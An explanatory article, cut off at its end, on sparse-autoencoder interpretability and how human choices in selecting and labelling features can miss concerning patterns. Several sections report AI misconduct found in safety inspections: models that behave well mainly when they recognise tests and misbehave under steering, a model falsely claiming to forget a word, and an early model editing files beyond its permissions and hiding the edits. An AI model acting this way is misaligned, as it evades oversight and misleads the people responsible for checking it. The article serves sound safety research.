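# Human judgement in choosing interpretability features, and how concerning patterns can be missed

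## How features are learned and used to answer a safety question

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Much of this research now concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Part of the motive is safety, because a model's answers can look harmless while its internal processing contains something that would worry the people who deploy it. A widely used method breaks that processing into "features", units that each seem to stand for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a piece of code. The method can find millions of features in one model, so people, usually with help from other language models, select the few that seem relevant to their question and draw their conclusion from those. They can miss a concerning pattern at each of these stages.

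### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them through a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each activation between them contains 2,304 numbers. If the model detects that a prompt looks like a test, and this affects what it writes, the activations must contain some trace of it.

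Activations are hard to interpret one number at a time. In some layers these numbers are called neurons, and a single neuron usually responds to several concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a tiny language model with 512 such neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Other concepts hardly showed up in individual neurons. The model represented Arabic script, for example, but spread it over many neurons. Among the twenty texts that most activated each neuron, Arabic script appeared in only one text, for one neuron, so anyone who read the model neuron by neuron would have missed it.

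*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. Suppose a network stores each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all the numbers in the list. A list of 2,304 numbers has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The network can use those too, but then when one concept is active, its neighbours look slightly active as well. Elhage and colleagues call this effect interference and the whole arrangement superposition. Superposition is more useful when concepts are rare, because rare concepts seldom occur together and disrupt one another. In one experiment, a small network had to represent five features using two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When they were mostly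 absent, it represented more than two, with some interference.

Researchers have not settled how far this holds for large models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, leaves open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful. It also points to models in which some concepts are not represented as single directions. A method that looks only for directions may not find those concepts.

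### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of directions, the job is to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation and computes how strongly each feature is present. Its decoder adds up the feature directions in those amounts and tries to get the original activation back. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. With slightly simplified symbols, their encoder and decoder are:

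$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation and $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, the set that one SAE learns. For feature $i$, the encoder multiplies the activation by learned weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, sums the results and adds a learned offset $b_i$. ReLU then turns any negative result into zero. The output, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, is the strength of the feature on that token, which is zero for most features. The decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, sums the results and adds a constant list of numbers $\mathbf{b}$ to produce the reconstruction, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

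Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means an average over the training activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature. It includes the length of the direction, $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions. Researchers choose $\lambda$, which sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Some later designs don't use the penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*,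 describe one, TopK, that enforces sparsity by keeping only a limited number of the strongest features.

In a toy example, an SAE has to describe the activation (3, 4) using a dictionary of three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It can write the activation exactly as 3A + 4B or as 5C. The strengths add up to 7 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the loss is lower for 5C, even if the model had really put two separate concepts there. The formula doesn't measure meaning or safety. Researchers hope that descriptions with a low total strength will also make sense to people, and they often do. Bricken and colleagues' SAE found a feature for Arabic script that was not visible in the individual neurons. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

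Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% that the features do not describe. The researchers also made several choices before looking at any features. They picked the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to balance accuracy against sparsity, or how to tell whether they had balanced them well.

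### One inspection from question to verdict

Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of work into three steps: taking the network apart, describing the parts and checking the descriptions. In a safety inspection, researchers must also start with a question, select features partway through and end with a verdict. One such question is whether the model suspects it is being tested without saying so. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

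*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested more precisely, as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but does not cause the model to write anything acknowledging it. There is reason to expect such states, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal difference between tests and ordinary use in all six models it examined. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an investigation of almost exactly this question, completed before the model's release.

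To collect activations, the inspectors ran the model on several sets of test scenarios, including 100 artificial "honeypots" that tempt it to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. They used random documents and everyday chat questions as controls. Then they trained an SAE on the middle layer, compared the model with an earlier version, and ranked the features whose activity had grown most during the later stages of training.

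The next step was to label each feature with a short description of what it seems to stand for. A language model wrote most of the labels, and people wrote the rest after looking at the texts that activate a feature and the output words it makes more likely. One feature, which was active on false statements and invented terms and made words like "fake" and "fraud" more likely, was labelled "Fake or suspicious content".

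Anthropic picked four features to pursue from the ranked lists: the one just mentioned, "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". The team added six more by ad hoc methods, with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream". None of the ten is called "this is a test", so someone had to judge that a feature for fakery or dreams bears on the question. One of these methods was to look at which features were active when the model said it was being tested. This is sensible, but it biases the search toward awareness that the model states, when the question is about awareness it leaves unstated.

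A label is a guess about what a feature does, so the next step is to test it by intervening on the model and observing how its behaviour changes. Ablation removes a feature from the running model. When Bricken and colleagues ablated their Arabic feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activation, which *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) writes as $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d_f$, where $h$ is the activation, $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ steers the model away from the concept.

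Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from the ten features and from four further directions that the company had built from pairs of contrasting prompts. Without steering, the model called the honeypots a test more than 80% of the time and misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios. Steering made it mention tests less often in every case, and with some directions it also began to misbehave, though in at most 8–9% of the scenarios. Steering equally hard with ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehaviour, which makes it less likely that the steering had simply damaged the model. On a separate set of scenarios about financial crime, however, the misbehaviour rate stayed at zero with or without steering.

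The inspectors concluded that the model's good conduct depends partly on recognising tests. It is harder to tell how much of this depends on *unspoken* recognition, because the model stated its suspicions most of the time. The more direct evidence for unspoken recognition is limited. In one scenario, the unsteered model said nothing about a test and refused to delete incriminating files, but it deleted them when the inspectors suppressed a testing-related direction. They call this result suggestive. They also reported no sign of strategic deception, partly because no feature for deception or secrecy appeared among those that changed in training, but added that this absence does not rule deception out.

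### False alarms and misses

An inspection like this can go wrong in two ways. The findings can include a concerning pattern that the model does not have, which is a false alarm, or omit one that it does have, which is a miss.

False alarms are easy to raise because a model can have a concept without acting on it. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet harmless questions about itself, such as how it felt, the most active features included one for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They warned against reading malice into this, since a model might use the same feature while explaining that it is harmless. In the test-awareness example, honeypot stories are full of dubious payments and cover-ups, so a feature for suspicious content might be responding to those rather than to signs that the story is staged. But people can at least investigate a false alarm. They can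 read more of the texts that activate the feature, steer with it, compare it with random features, and drop it if it fails these checks.

When researchers miss a concerning pattern, they have nothing to investigate. If a model is aware that it is being tested, the trace of that awareness may be in a layer nobody examined, the SAE may not have learned a feature for it, or the feature may have been given an unremarkable label and not examined further. Each of these cases looks the same to researchers as a model with no such awareness. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare their findings with a complete list of the model's features, and no such list exists. Templeton and colleagues say they have no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contains and don't know how they would tell if they had found them all.

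Researchers can, however, make artificial data whose true features they know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and combined about 20 at a time into imitation activations. Some features appeared often and most appeared rarely, as seems to happen in real models. They trained four types of SAE on this data, giving each the correct dictionary size and sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, a respectable score. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

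Those percentages can't be assumed to hold for real models. The data were artificial, and TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. But in real models too, an SAE can get a good reconstruction score while missing most of the features. Other scores may not help much either. On activations from real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which they had held either the directions or the activation patterns at or near random values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90.

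### Relevance and coverage

Two things therefore have to go right. The first is the feature's relevance to the safety question, which depends on what people have asked. For example, the sixth feature on Anthropic's honeypot list responds to colons after field names in JSON, a format that software uses to exchange data. This feature is probably irrelevant to a question about deception. Its relevance to a question about test awareness is less clear, because if artificial scenarios tend to come in a certain format, the format may help the model recognise them. The inspectors did not include this feature among the ten they chose to test. They may well have been right to leave it out, but that was a judgement that another reader of the list could have made differently.

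The second is coverage, the share of the model's relevant patterns that a feature set can reveal. People can count the patterns the set reveals by inspecting it, but they don't know how many patterns in the model bear on the safety question. Having every feature would solve this, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) notes that an SAE's features aren't guaranteed to be exhaustive.

A dictionary can also cover one question well and another poorly. It could contain every feature that matters for test awareness while lacking most of the world's street names, and even millions of sensible features may not include the one that matters for a given question. Sharkey and colleagues note that SAEs trained on general web text usually have no good feature for refusing a harmful request, while SAEs trained on chat conversations do. An inspector using the first kind could label every feature correctly and still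 learn little about refusal.

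## How people decide which features to examine

The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet covers only one layer of the model, but its 34 million features are too many for anyone to read. About 12 million of them are live, meaning that they were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Spending one minute on each live feature would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of full-time work, and a minute is a short time to look through a set of texts and decide what they have in common.

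Templeton and colleagues found that all their search methods worked much better once a language model had written a short label for each feature. But reading 12 million labels at three seconds each would still take 10,000 hours, so people have to choose a rule for making a short list and then choose features from it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces a newer tool, notes more generally that SAEs and similar methods "don't speak for themselves".

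### Searching with prompts

Templeton and colleagues mainly looked for features by writing a prompt about a concept and checking which features were most active on a chosen token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was one for the bridge itself. The next four responded, respectively, to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

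Searching for features with a prompt works well for a landmark because the prompt can name it. For a safety question, the researcher has to guess a situation in which the model would use the concept, pick a token, and decide how far down the list of active features to read. The search can miss a feature that becomes active two sentences later, or one that ranks fiftieth on the chosen token.

People can easily overlook even a feature near the top of the list. In one case, Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed to have done so. Among the features active just before its reply, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they raised it to twice its normal maximum, the model revealed the word and said it could not really forget. They write that they might not have predicted this feature's involvement. Someone scanning the list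 for "lying" or "deception" could easily have missed it.

The most active features on a prompt often concern punctuation, grammar or particular words. To filter these out, the researchers kept features that were active on every prompt in a set about the concept and discarded those that were also active on "negative" prompts about something else. When they asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, for example, they used a question about the weather as the negative prompt. The remaining features included ones for robots, ghosts, entrapment, and people who say they are fine when they may not be.

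The negative prompt determines which features count as background. The weather question is meant to remove features that the model uses in any conversation, but a concerning pattern could be one of them. If a feature for the suspicion of being tested were active in every conversation, it would be active on the weather question too, and the filter would remove it. Requiring a feature to be active on every positive prompt also removes features that respond to only some forms of the concept. Claude models wrote some of the prompts, such as those about AIs pretending to be good, so those searches also depended on how Claude portrays such an AI.

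With enough examples, a researcher can use a simple classifier to compare features. Templeton and colleagues trained one on the features' activity in secure and vulnerable code, and used it to find a feature for security vulnerabilities. When they amplified this feature, the model wrote code with a buffer overflow, a common security bug. Someone still has to judge which pieces of code count as vulnerable. If the examples leave out a kind of vulnerability, the classifier may miss a feature for it.

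### Searching among neighbours

Once researchers have one relevant feature, they can look for others with similar directions. Templeton and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two features is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are at right angles. By this measure, features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, are close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and features for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still.

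Features that are closer together in the dictionary tend to be closer in meaning, but a researcher still has to decide where to start searching and when to stop. One region near the internal-conflict feature from the forgetting example concerns balancing trade-offs, and another close to it concerns opposing principles and legal conflict. Features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are relatively far from both. Someone investigating whether a model "knows" it is doing wrong would probably want the guilt features, but could stop before reaching them. The method also can't find a concern whose direction is unlike that of any feature the researcher already has.

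### Ranking by activity or by effect

All these searches find features by what activates them, or by their resemblance to features found that way. But a feature can be very active without affecting what the model writes. Ablating a feature tests its effect directly, but this is slow because it takes one run of the model for each active feature at each token. With up to 300 features active on a typical token, a twenty-token prompt could need thousands of runs.

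Attribution is a faster estimate. The researcher picks two possible next words and looks at the difference between their logits, the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. For the words "Sacramento" and "Albany", the attribution of feature $i$ at one token is:

$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\left(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}}\right)$$

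Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's strength and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its direction, as before, and $\ell$ is a logit. The gradient, $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}$, is a list of how much the difference would change if each number in the activation changed slightly. Suppose a punctuation feature has strength 10, but its direction hardly affects the choice, so the rest of the formula comes to 0.1. A feature for California has strength 2, and the rest of the formula comes to 1.5. The punctuation feature is five times as active, but its attribution is 1, while the California feature's is 3.

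Templeton and colleagues tried this on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Claude 3 Sonnet correctly continues with "Sacramento". To answer, the model has to connect Bryant, who played for the Los Angeles Lakers, with California, and California with its capital. The researchers ablated each active feature from their dictionary of about 1 million. The five whose removal most weakened "Sacramento" relative to "Albany" were features for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers.

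Several of these features ranked low by activation. The Lakers feature was 70th, the California feature 97th, and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Because the ranking method determines which features a reader sees, someone who examined only the fifty most active would have missed all three and might have concluded that the model had memorised the answer. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest ablation effect, compared with only three of the ten most active features.

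The difference is sometimes smaller. Another prompt was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", which the model continues with "sad". The features that mattered most were for wanting to be alone and for sadness. The first of these also ranked highest by activation, excluding features that respond to the start of any text. Next came features for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". Across these two examples, attribution correlated with ablation effect at about 0.81, while activation correlated with it at only 0.12.

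Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". With a different word in place of "Albany", both attribution and ablation could bring up general features for trivia questions or geography. On some other prompts, the researchers mostly found features for the input and output words. They suspect the interesting computation in these cases happened at a layer they had not studied.

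Attribution also requires someone to choose which output to explain. When the researchers asked a model how to make methamphetamine and compared possible words after "I", the feature that contributed most to "cannot" was a general one for harmful content. This is useful for studying refusals. But if a model recognises a test and would have behaved well anyway, the recognition has little effect on its next word, so attribution ranks the feature for it low. Ranking by activation might work better for an inspector who wants to know whether the model recognised the test.

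### Lists of concerns

Whichever ranking they use, researchers still have to decide which features matter for safety. Templeton and colleagues published a list of about 90 features potentially relevant to safety research, under eleven headings such as "power-seeking behavior" and "weapons of mass destruction". The less obvious entries include a feature for Universal Paperclips, a computer game about an AI that makes paperclips, which is listed under the dangers of AI. The heading "situational awareness" covers five features, for things like spying on someone or suddenly feeling uneasy, but none for a model suspecting that it is being tested.

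More recently, researchers have handed some of this work to language models. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, studied reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during its training. A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people or other models preferred and one that they rejected. Shi and colleagues trained small reward models on about 102,000 pairs chosen for their bearing on safety, and an SAE with 16,384 features on the reward model's activations. For each feature, they added up its strength at the end of the preferred responses, $h_i^+$, and of the rejected ones, $h_i^-$, and calculated a contrast score:

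$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features. It stops small totals from producing extreme scores, but it also pushes rare features down the ranking. If $C$ is 20, a feature with totals of 30 and 10 gets a score of 0.33. A rare feature with totals of 3 and 0 gets 0.13, even though it was active only in preferred responses.

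Shi and colleagues then gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, examples of text that activated each of the top-ranked features and asked it to rate the feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. A 5 means "strongly safety-related", such as unsafe content or refusals, and a 1 means no relevance, such as everyday queries. The researchers kept features that scored 5 and used 32 of them. On 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o gave the same score as human raters more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

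The agreement is good, but people and GPT-4o used the same scale, so it shows only that GPT-4o can apply the scale much as people do, not whether the scale is the right one. A feature for scenes that look staged involves no unsafe content or refusal, so it could well score 2 or 3 and drop out. It might not even reach GPT-4o, since a feature equally active in preferred and rejected responses has a contrast score of zero.

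The 32 features carry information about safety as the training data define it. Shi and colleagues used them to find the pairs that most strongly favoured safe responses, and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 5% of the data. After retraining, the safety score of their smaller reward model fell from 92.3 to 71.8, whereas swapping random pairs gave a score of 92.8. This doesn't establish that the other 16,352 features are irrelevant. The score fell further with 64 features, to 65.7, but it was also slightly lower with 16, at 70.3, so it isn't clear from these results how many features would be enough.

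In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) published a much larger collection of 1,758 safety-related features, covering pornography, politics, violence and terror. The features came from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers found them using about 10,000 pairs of queries. In each pair, a language model had rewritten the original query to remove one concept and keep everything else as similar as possible. For instance, a request for a picture of a girl in revealing clothes became a request for a picture of a girl in modest clothes.

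Some of these pairs contain political judgements. One original query describes a devoted Christian from the Almighty God Church, and the rewritten version makes the person a Baptist. The researchers label the removed concept "politics" and "cult". A team in another country might have labelled the same query "religious freedom", or not considered it a risk at all. Its search would then have favoured different features.

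Weng and colleagues kept a feature if it passed two thresholds. At least three quarters of the queries that activated it had to contain the concept (precision), and it had to be active on more than a fifth of the queries with the concept (recall). Suppose there are 100 pairs of queries, each with an original that contains the concept and a rewritten version that doesn't. A feature that is active on 30 originals and 5 rewritten versions passes, with a precision of 86% and a recall of 30%. A feature that is active on 15 originals and no rewritten versions has perfect precision but a recall of only 15%, so it fails, even though it might be the only feature for some unusual form of the danger.

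The number of features they found also depended heavily on a setting they chose before any of this. They trained several SAEs on the same part of the same layer, with dictionaries of the same size, and varied only how many features each SAE could use per token:

| Features allowed per token | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
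| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE with the most accurate reconstructions gave no safety features. Weng and colleagues sensibly preferred the setting that gave the most safety features, but this makes it hard to conclude much from the total. The count of 1,160 depends on the SAE, the query pairs and the thresholds as well as the model.

Even within a listed domain, the selected features can miss a case. Weng and colleagues asked the model about the main function of 20 pornographic websites, 50 times each, and tracked three features that generally correlated with its recognition of adult content. For OnlyFans, the model confidently identified adult content, but the three features were hardly active. The researchers suggest that the model may have relied on features they had not observed, or that its internal link between the site and explicit content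 may be weak. If the first explanation is right, someone who watched only these three features would have underestimated what the model knew.

The gaps are larger outside the four domains. Weng and colleagues themselves name privacy leaks, models that copy themselves, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to hide other aims. Their list mostly covers dangerous subjects that can come up in a conversation, but these concerns include things a model might do on its own initiative, and it could do them while discussing something as harmless as file names.

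### Selection before a release

AI companies also make these choices when they assess a model for release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, 2026, discusses features with names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card's methods, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used attribution to identify features with a causal role. An automated system also flagged records of the model's training in which a feature reached the 99th percentile of its activity.

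Flagging records where chosen features are strongly active is more practical than having people read a huge number of records, and it turned up real episodes. In one, the feature for guilt and shame was active on words like "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. But people still have to decide which features to watch and where to set the cut-off, and a high cut-off may not suit every feature. *White-Box Interpretability* also reports that features for wrongdoing promoted the forbidden action at moderate strength but led the model to refuse at high strength. If so, the most extreme activations could include many refusals, while some of the actions that inspectors care about most fall below the cut-off.

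In other cases, the investigators already knew about the bad behaviour. kenhuangus, a newsletter about AI agents, describes an early version of the model that found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then hid the edits from the change history. In such episodes, features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during the relevant reasoning. This is decent evidence that these features respond to cover-ups, but weaker evidence that they would reveal one nobody had noticed, because the investigators knew where to look and what kind of feature to expect.

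The summary lists further limits. Anthropic ran the SAE analyses on various early versions of the model, which may behave differently from the final one, and a feature's effects can change in the later stages of training. The SAEs may also have been too small to capture every relevant feature, and neither attribution nor a percentile cut-off could have selected any they missed.

### Controlling false discoveries

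Testing many features at once creates a statistical problem. If a researcher tests 32,768 features for a link with some property, using a test with a 5% error rate, about 1,600 will pass by chance even if none has a real link. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapts a method called Model-X knockoffs to deal with this. The aim is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the features selected:

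$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{irrelevant features selected}}{\max(1,\ \text{all features selected})}\right]$$

Enkhbayar tested the method on sentiment, using 4,096 film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative. The model was Pythia-70M, a very small open language model, with an SAE of 32,768 features. The method needs a reliable estimate of how the features vary together, which is hard to get when there are more features than sentences, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average strength.

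Next, the computer generates a knockoff for each feature, a column of random numbers that imitates the feature's statistical relationships with all the others. It does this without using the sentiment labels, so any connection between a knockoff and sentiment beyond what the real features explain is accidental. If the imitation is good enough, swapping a feature with its knockoff doesn't change the overall statistical pattern of the features.

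Enkhbayar then trained a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 columns, real and fake together. The classifier gives each column a weight, and a feature's score is the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

A feature that tells the classifier nothing new about sentiment should beat its knockoff about as often as it loses. Large negative scores therefore give an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to chance. The method selects every feature with a score of at least $\tau$, the smallest cut-off $t$ that satisfies:

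$$\frac{1 + L(t)}{\max(1,\ H(t))} \le q$$

Here $H(t)$ is the number of features that score $t$ or higher, $L(t)$ is the number that score $-t$ or lower, and $q$ is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept. Enkhbayar set $q$ at 10%. The cut-off was 0.158, and 129 features passed, so at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and one more would have raised it above 10%.

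On average, then, no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false discoveries. This guarantee depends on the quality of the knockoffs, which Enkhbayar generated as if the features followed a normal distribution. SAE features are zero most of the time, so this is only an approximation. Still, the method improves on picking whichever features look convincing, and an inspector could use it to discard many false alarms before examining them.

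Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the 512 features are noise or spurious correlations. The method can't support that, because a feature can also fail when its signal is weak, when there are too few sentences, or when another feature already supplies the same information. The highest score among the rejected features was 0.157, just below the cut-off, and a feature that scores 0.157 isn't meaningfully less related to sentiment than one that scores 0.158.

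The false discovery rate does not measure how many relevant features a method misses. Suppose 40 features bear on a safety question and the method selects 10, of which 9 are relevant. The share of false discoveries is 10%, as intended, but the method has found fewer than a quarter of the relevant features. A method that selected nothing would have a false discovery rate of zero. In Enkhbayar's experiment, the activity filter removed 32,256 of the 32,768 features before the statistical analysis began. Enkhbayar acknowledges that it may have removed rare but important ones. Among the 512 that remained, the feature with the third-highest score was active on only 5% of the inputs.

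## What a feature's label does and does not establish

The person reading a short list of features mostly sees labels, whatever rule produced the list. When a feature labelled "deception" stays inactive throughout a conversation, the natural conclusion that the model isn't deceiving anyone is safe only if the feature would have been active during a deception. The usual ways of writing and checking labels hardly test this.

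### How a label is written and scored

To label a feature, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and collect passages that strongly activate the feature. A second language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. An early project used OpenAI's GPT-4 to do this for about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) later audited the results in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Researchers now label SAE features in much the same way.

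Researchers score a label by testing whether it helps a language model predict when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of this test. In simulation, the language model reads the label and guesses how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activity. In detection, it picks out the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges which passages have the activating tokens marked. All three tests compare the label with text that the model under study reads, so they don't measure how the feature affects the text that model writes.

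A label's meaning can also be unclear. More than 30% of the explanations in the GPT-4 project contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. Longer descriptions aren't necessarily more reliable. Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in full sentences, but their descriptions can contain false statements.

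### Precision and sensitivity

A label can be wrong in two ways. The feature may be active when the concept is absent, or silent when the concept is present. Precision and recall, which Weng and colleagues used as thresholds for choosing features, measure these two errors. Recall is also called sensitivity. Suppose a feature has the label "lying", and someone has checked 10,000 texts by hand and found a lie in 100 of them:

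| | Text contains a lie | Text contains no lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Feature silent | 82 | 9,898 | 9,980 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 20 texts that activate the feature, 18 contain a lie, so its precision is 90%. The feature activates on only 18 of the 100 texts that contain a lie, so its sensitivity is 18%. A person who reads the 20 texts that activate the feature will probably think the label is excellent, because they won't see the 82 lies that the feature missed. Adding a few random texts hardly helps, because five texts drawn at random from those that don't activate the feature have only a 4% chance of including a missed lie.

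Huang and colleagues make the same point about the GPT-4 project, which scored each label on ten passages, five with the highest activity and five chosen at random. They imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label can get a perfect score unless one of the random passages contains "2001", even though the neuron does not respond to half of what the label describes.

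How worried an inspector should be when the "lying" feature activates depends on its precision, the share of its activations that involve lying. If the feature is inactive, the inspector needs to know its sensitivity, the share of lies that activate it. The examples used to label the feature provide very little evidence about its sensitivity.

Huang and colleagues measured sensitivity and precision for 300 neurons, drawn at random from the roughly 0.6% with the best-scoring explanations. For each neuron, another language model listed twenty words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each one in a sentence. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of these sentences, which is the sensitivity. The researchers also collected text that activated each neuron and checked whether it fitted the explanation. Only 50% did, which is the precision. (The paper calls the first figure "precision"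 and the second "recall".) A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence, inactive on "Thursday" in another, and active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The explanations still did much better than explanations assigned to neurons at random, averaging 0.56 compared with 0.00 on a combined measure of precision and sensitivity that runs from 0 to 1. Neurons are also a hard case, because a single neuron usually responds to several concepts. But these explanations had the best automated scores, and they were wrong about a third of the time in one direction and half the time in the other.

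### The interpretability illusion

Top examples can also be misleading about precision, because they depend on which texts the researcher uses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied an older language model from Google. On questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. On Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described events, such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. A researcher who used only one of these sources would have confidently given the neuron a clear label that did not fit the top sentences from the other two.

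To find out how common this was, the researchers showed two annotators sets of ten sentences from four sources. Some sets contained the sentences that activated a neuron most, some contained those furthest along a randomly chosen direction, and some contained random sentences. The annotators did not know whether they were looking at top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets, and 14% of the random-sentence sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

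The result for random directions is more troubling, because nobody had any reason to think these directions meant anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Each source of sentences also occupies its own region, so the top ten from a new source are different neighbours and show a different pattern.

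The study came before SAEs were in common use on language models, and SAE features are not random directions, but its advice to test a label on several kinds of text still applies. An inspector may use labels based on general web text to interpret a model that is editing files or operating a company's software. The text in those tasks differs more from general web text than Quora differs from Wikipedia.

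### Features that miss their own concept

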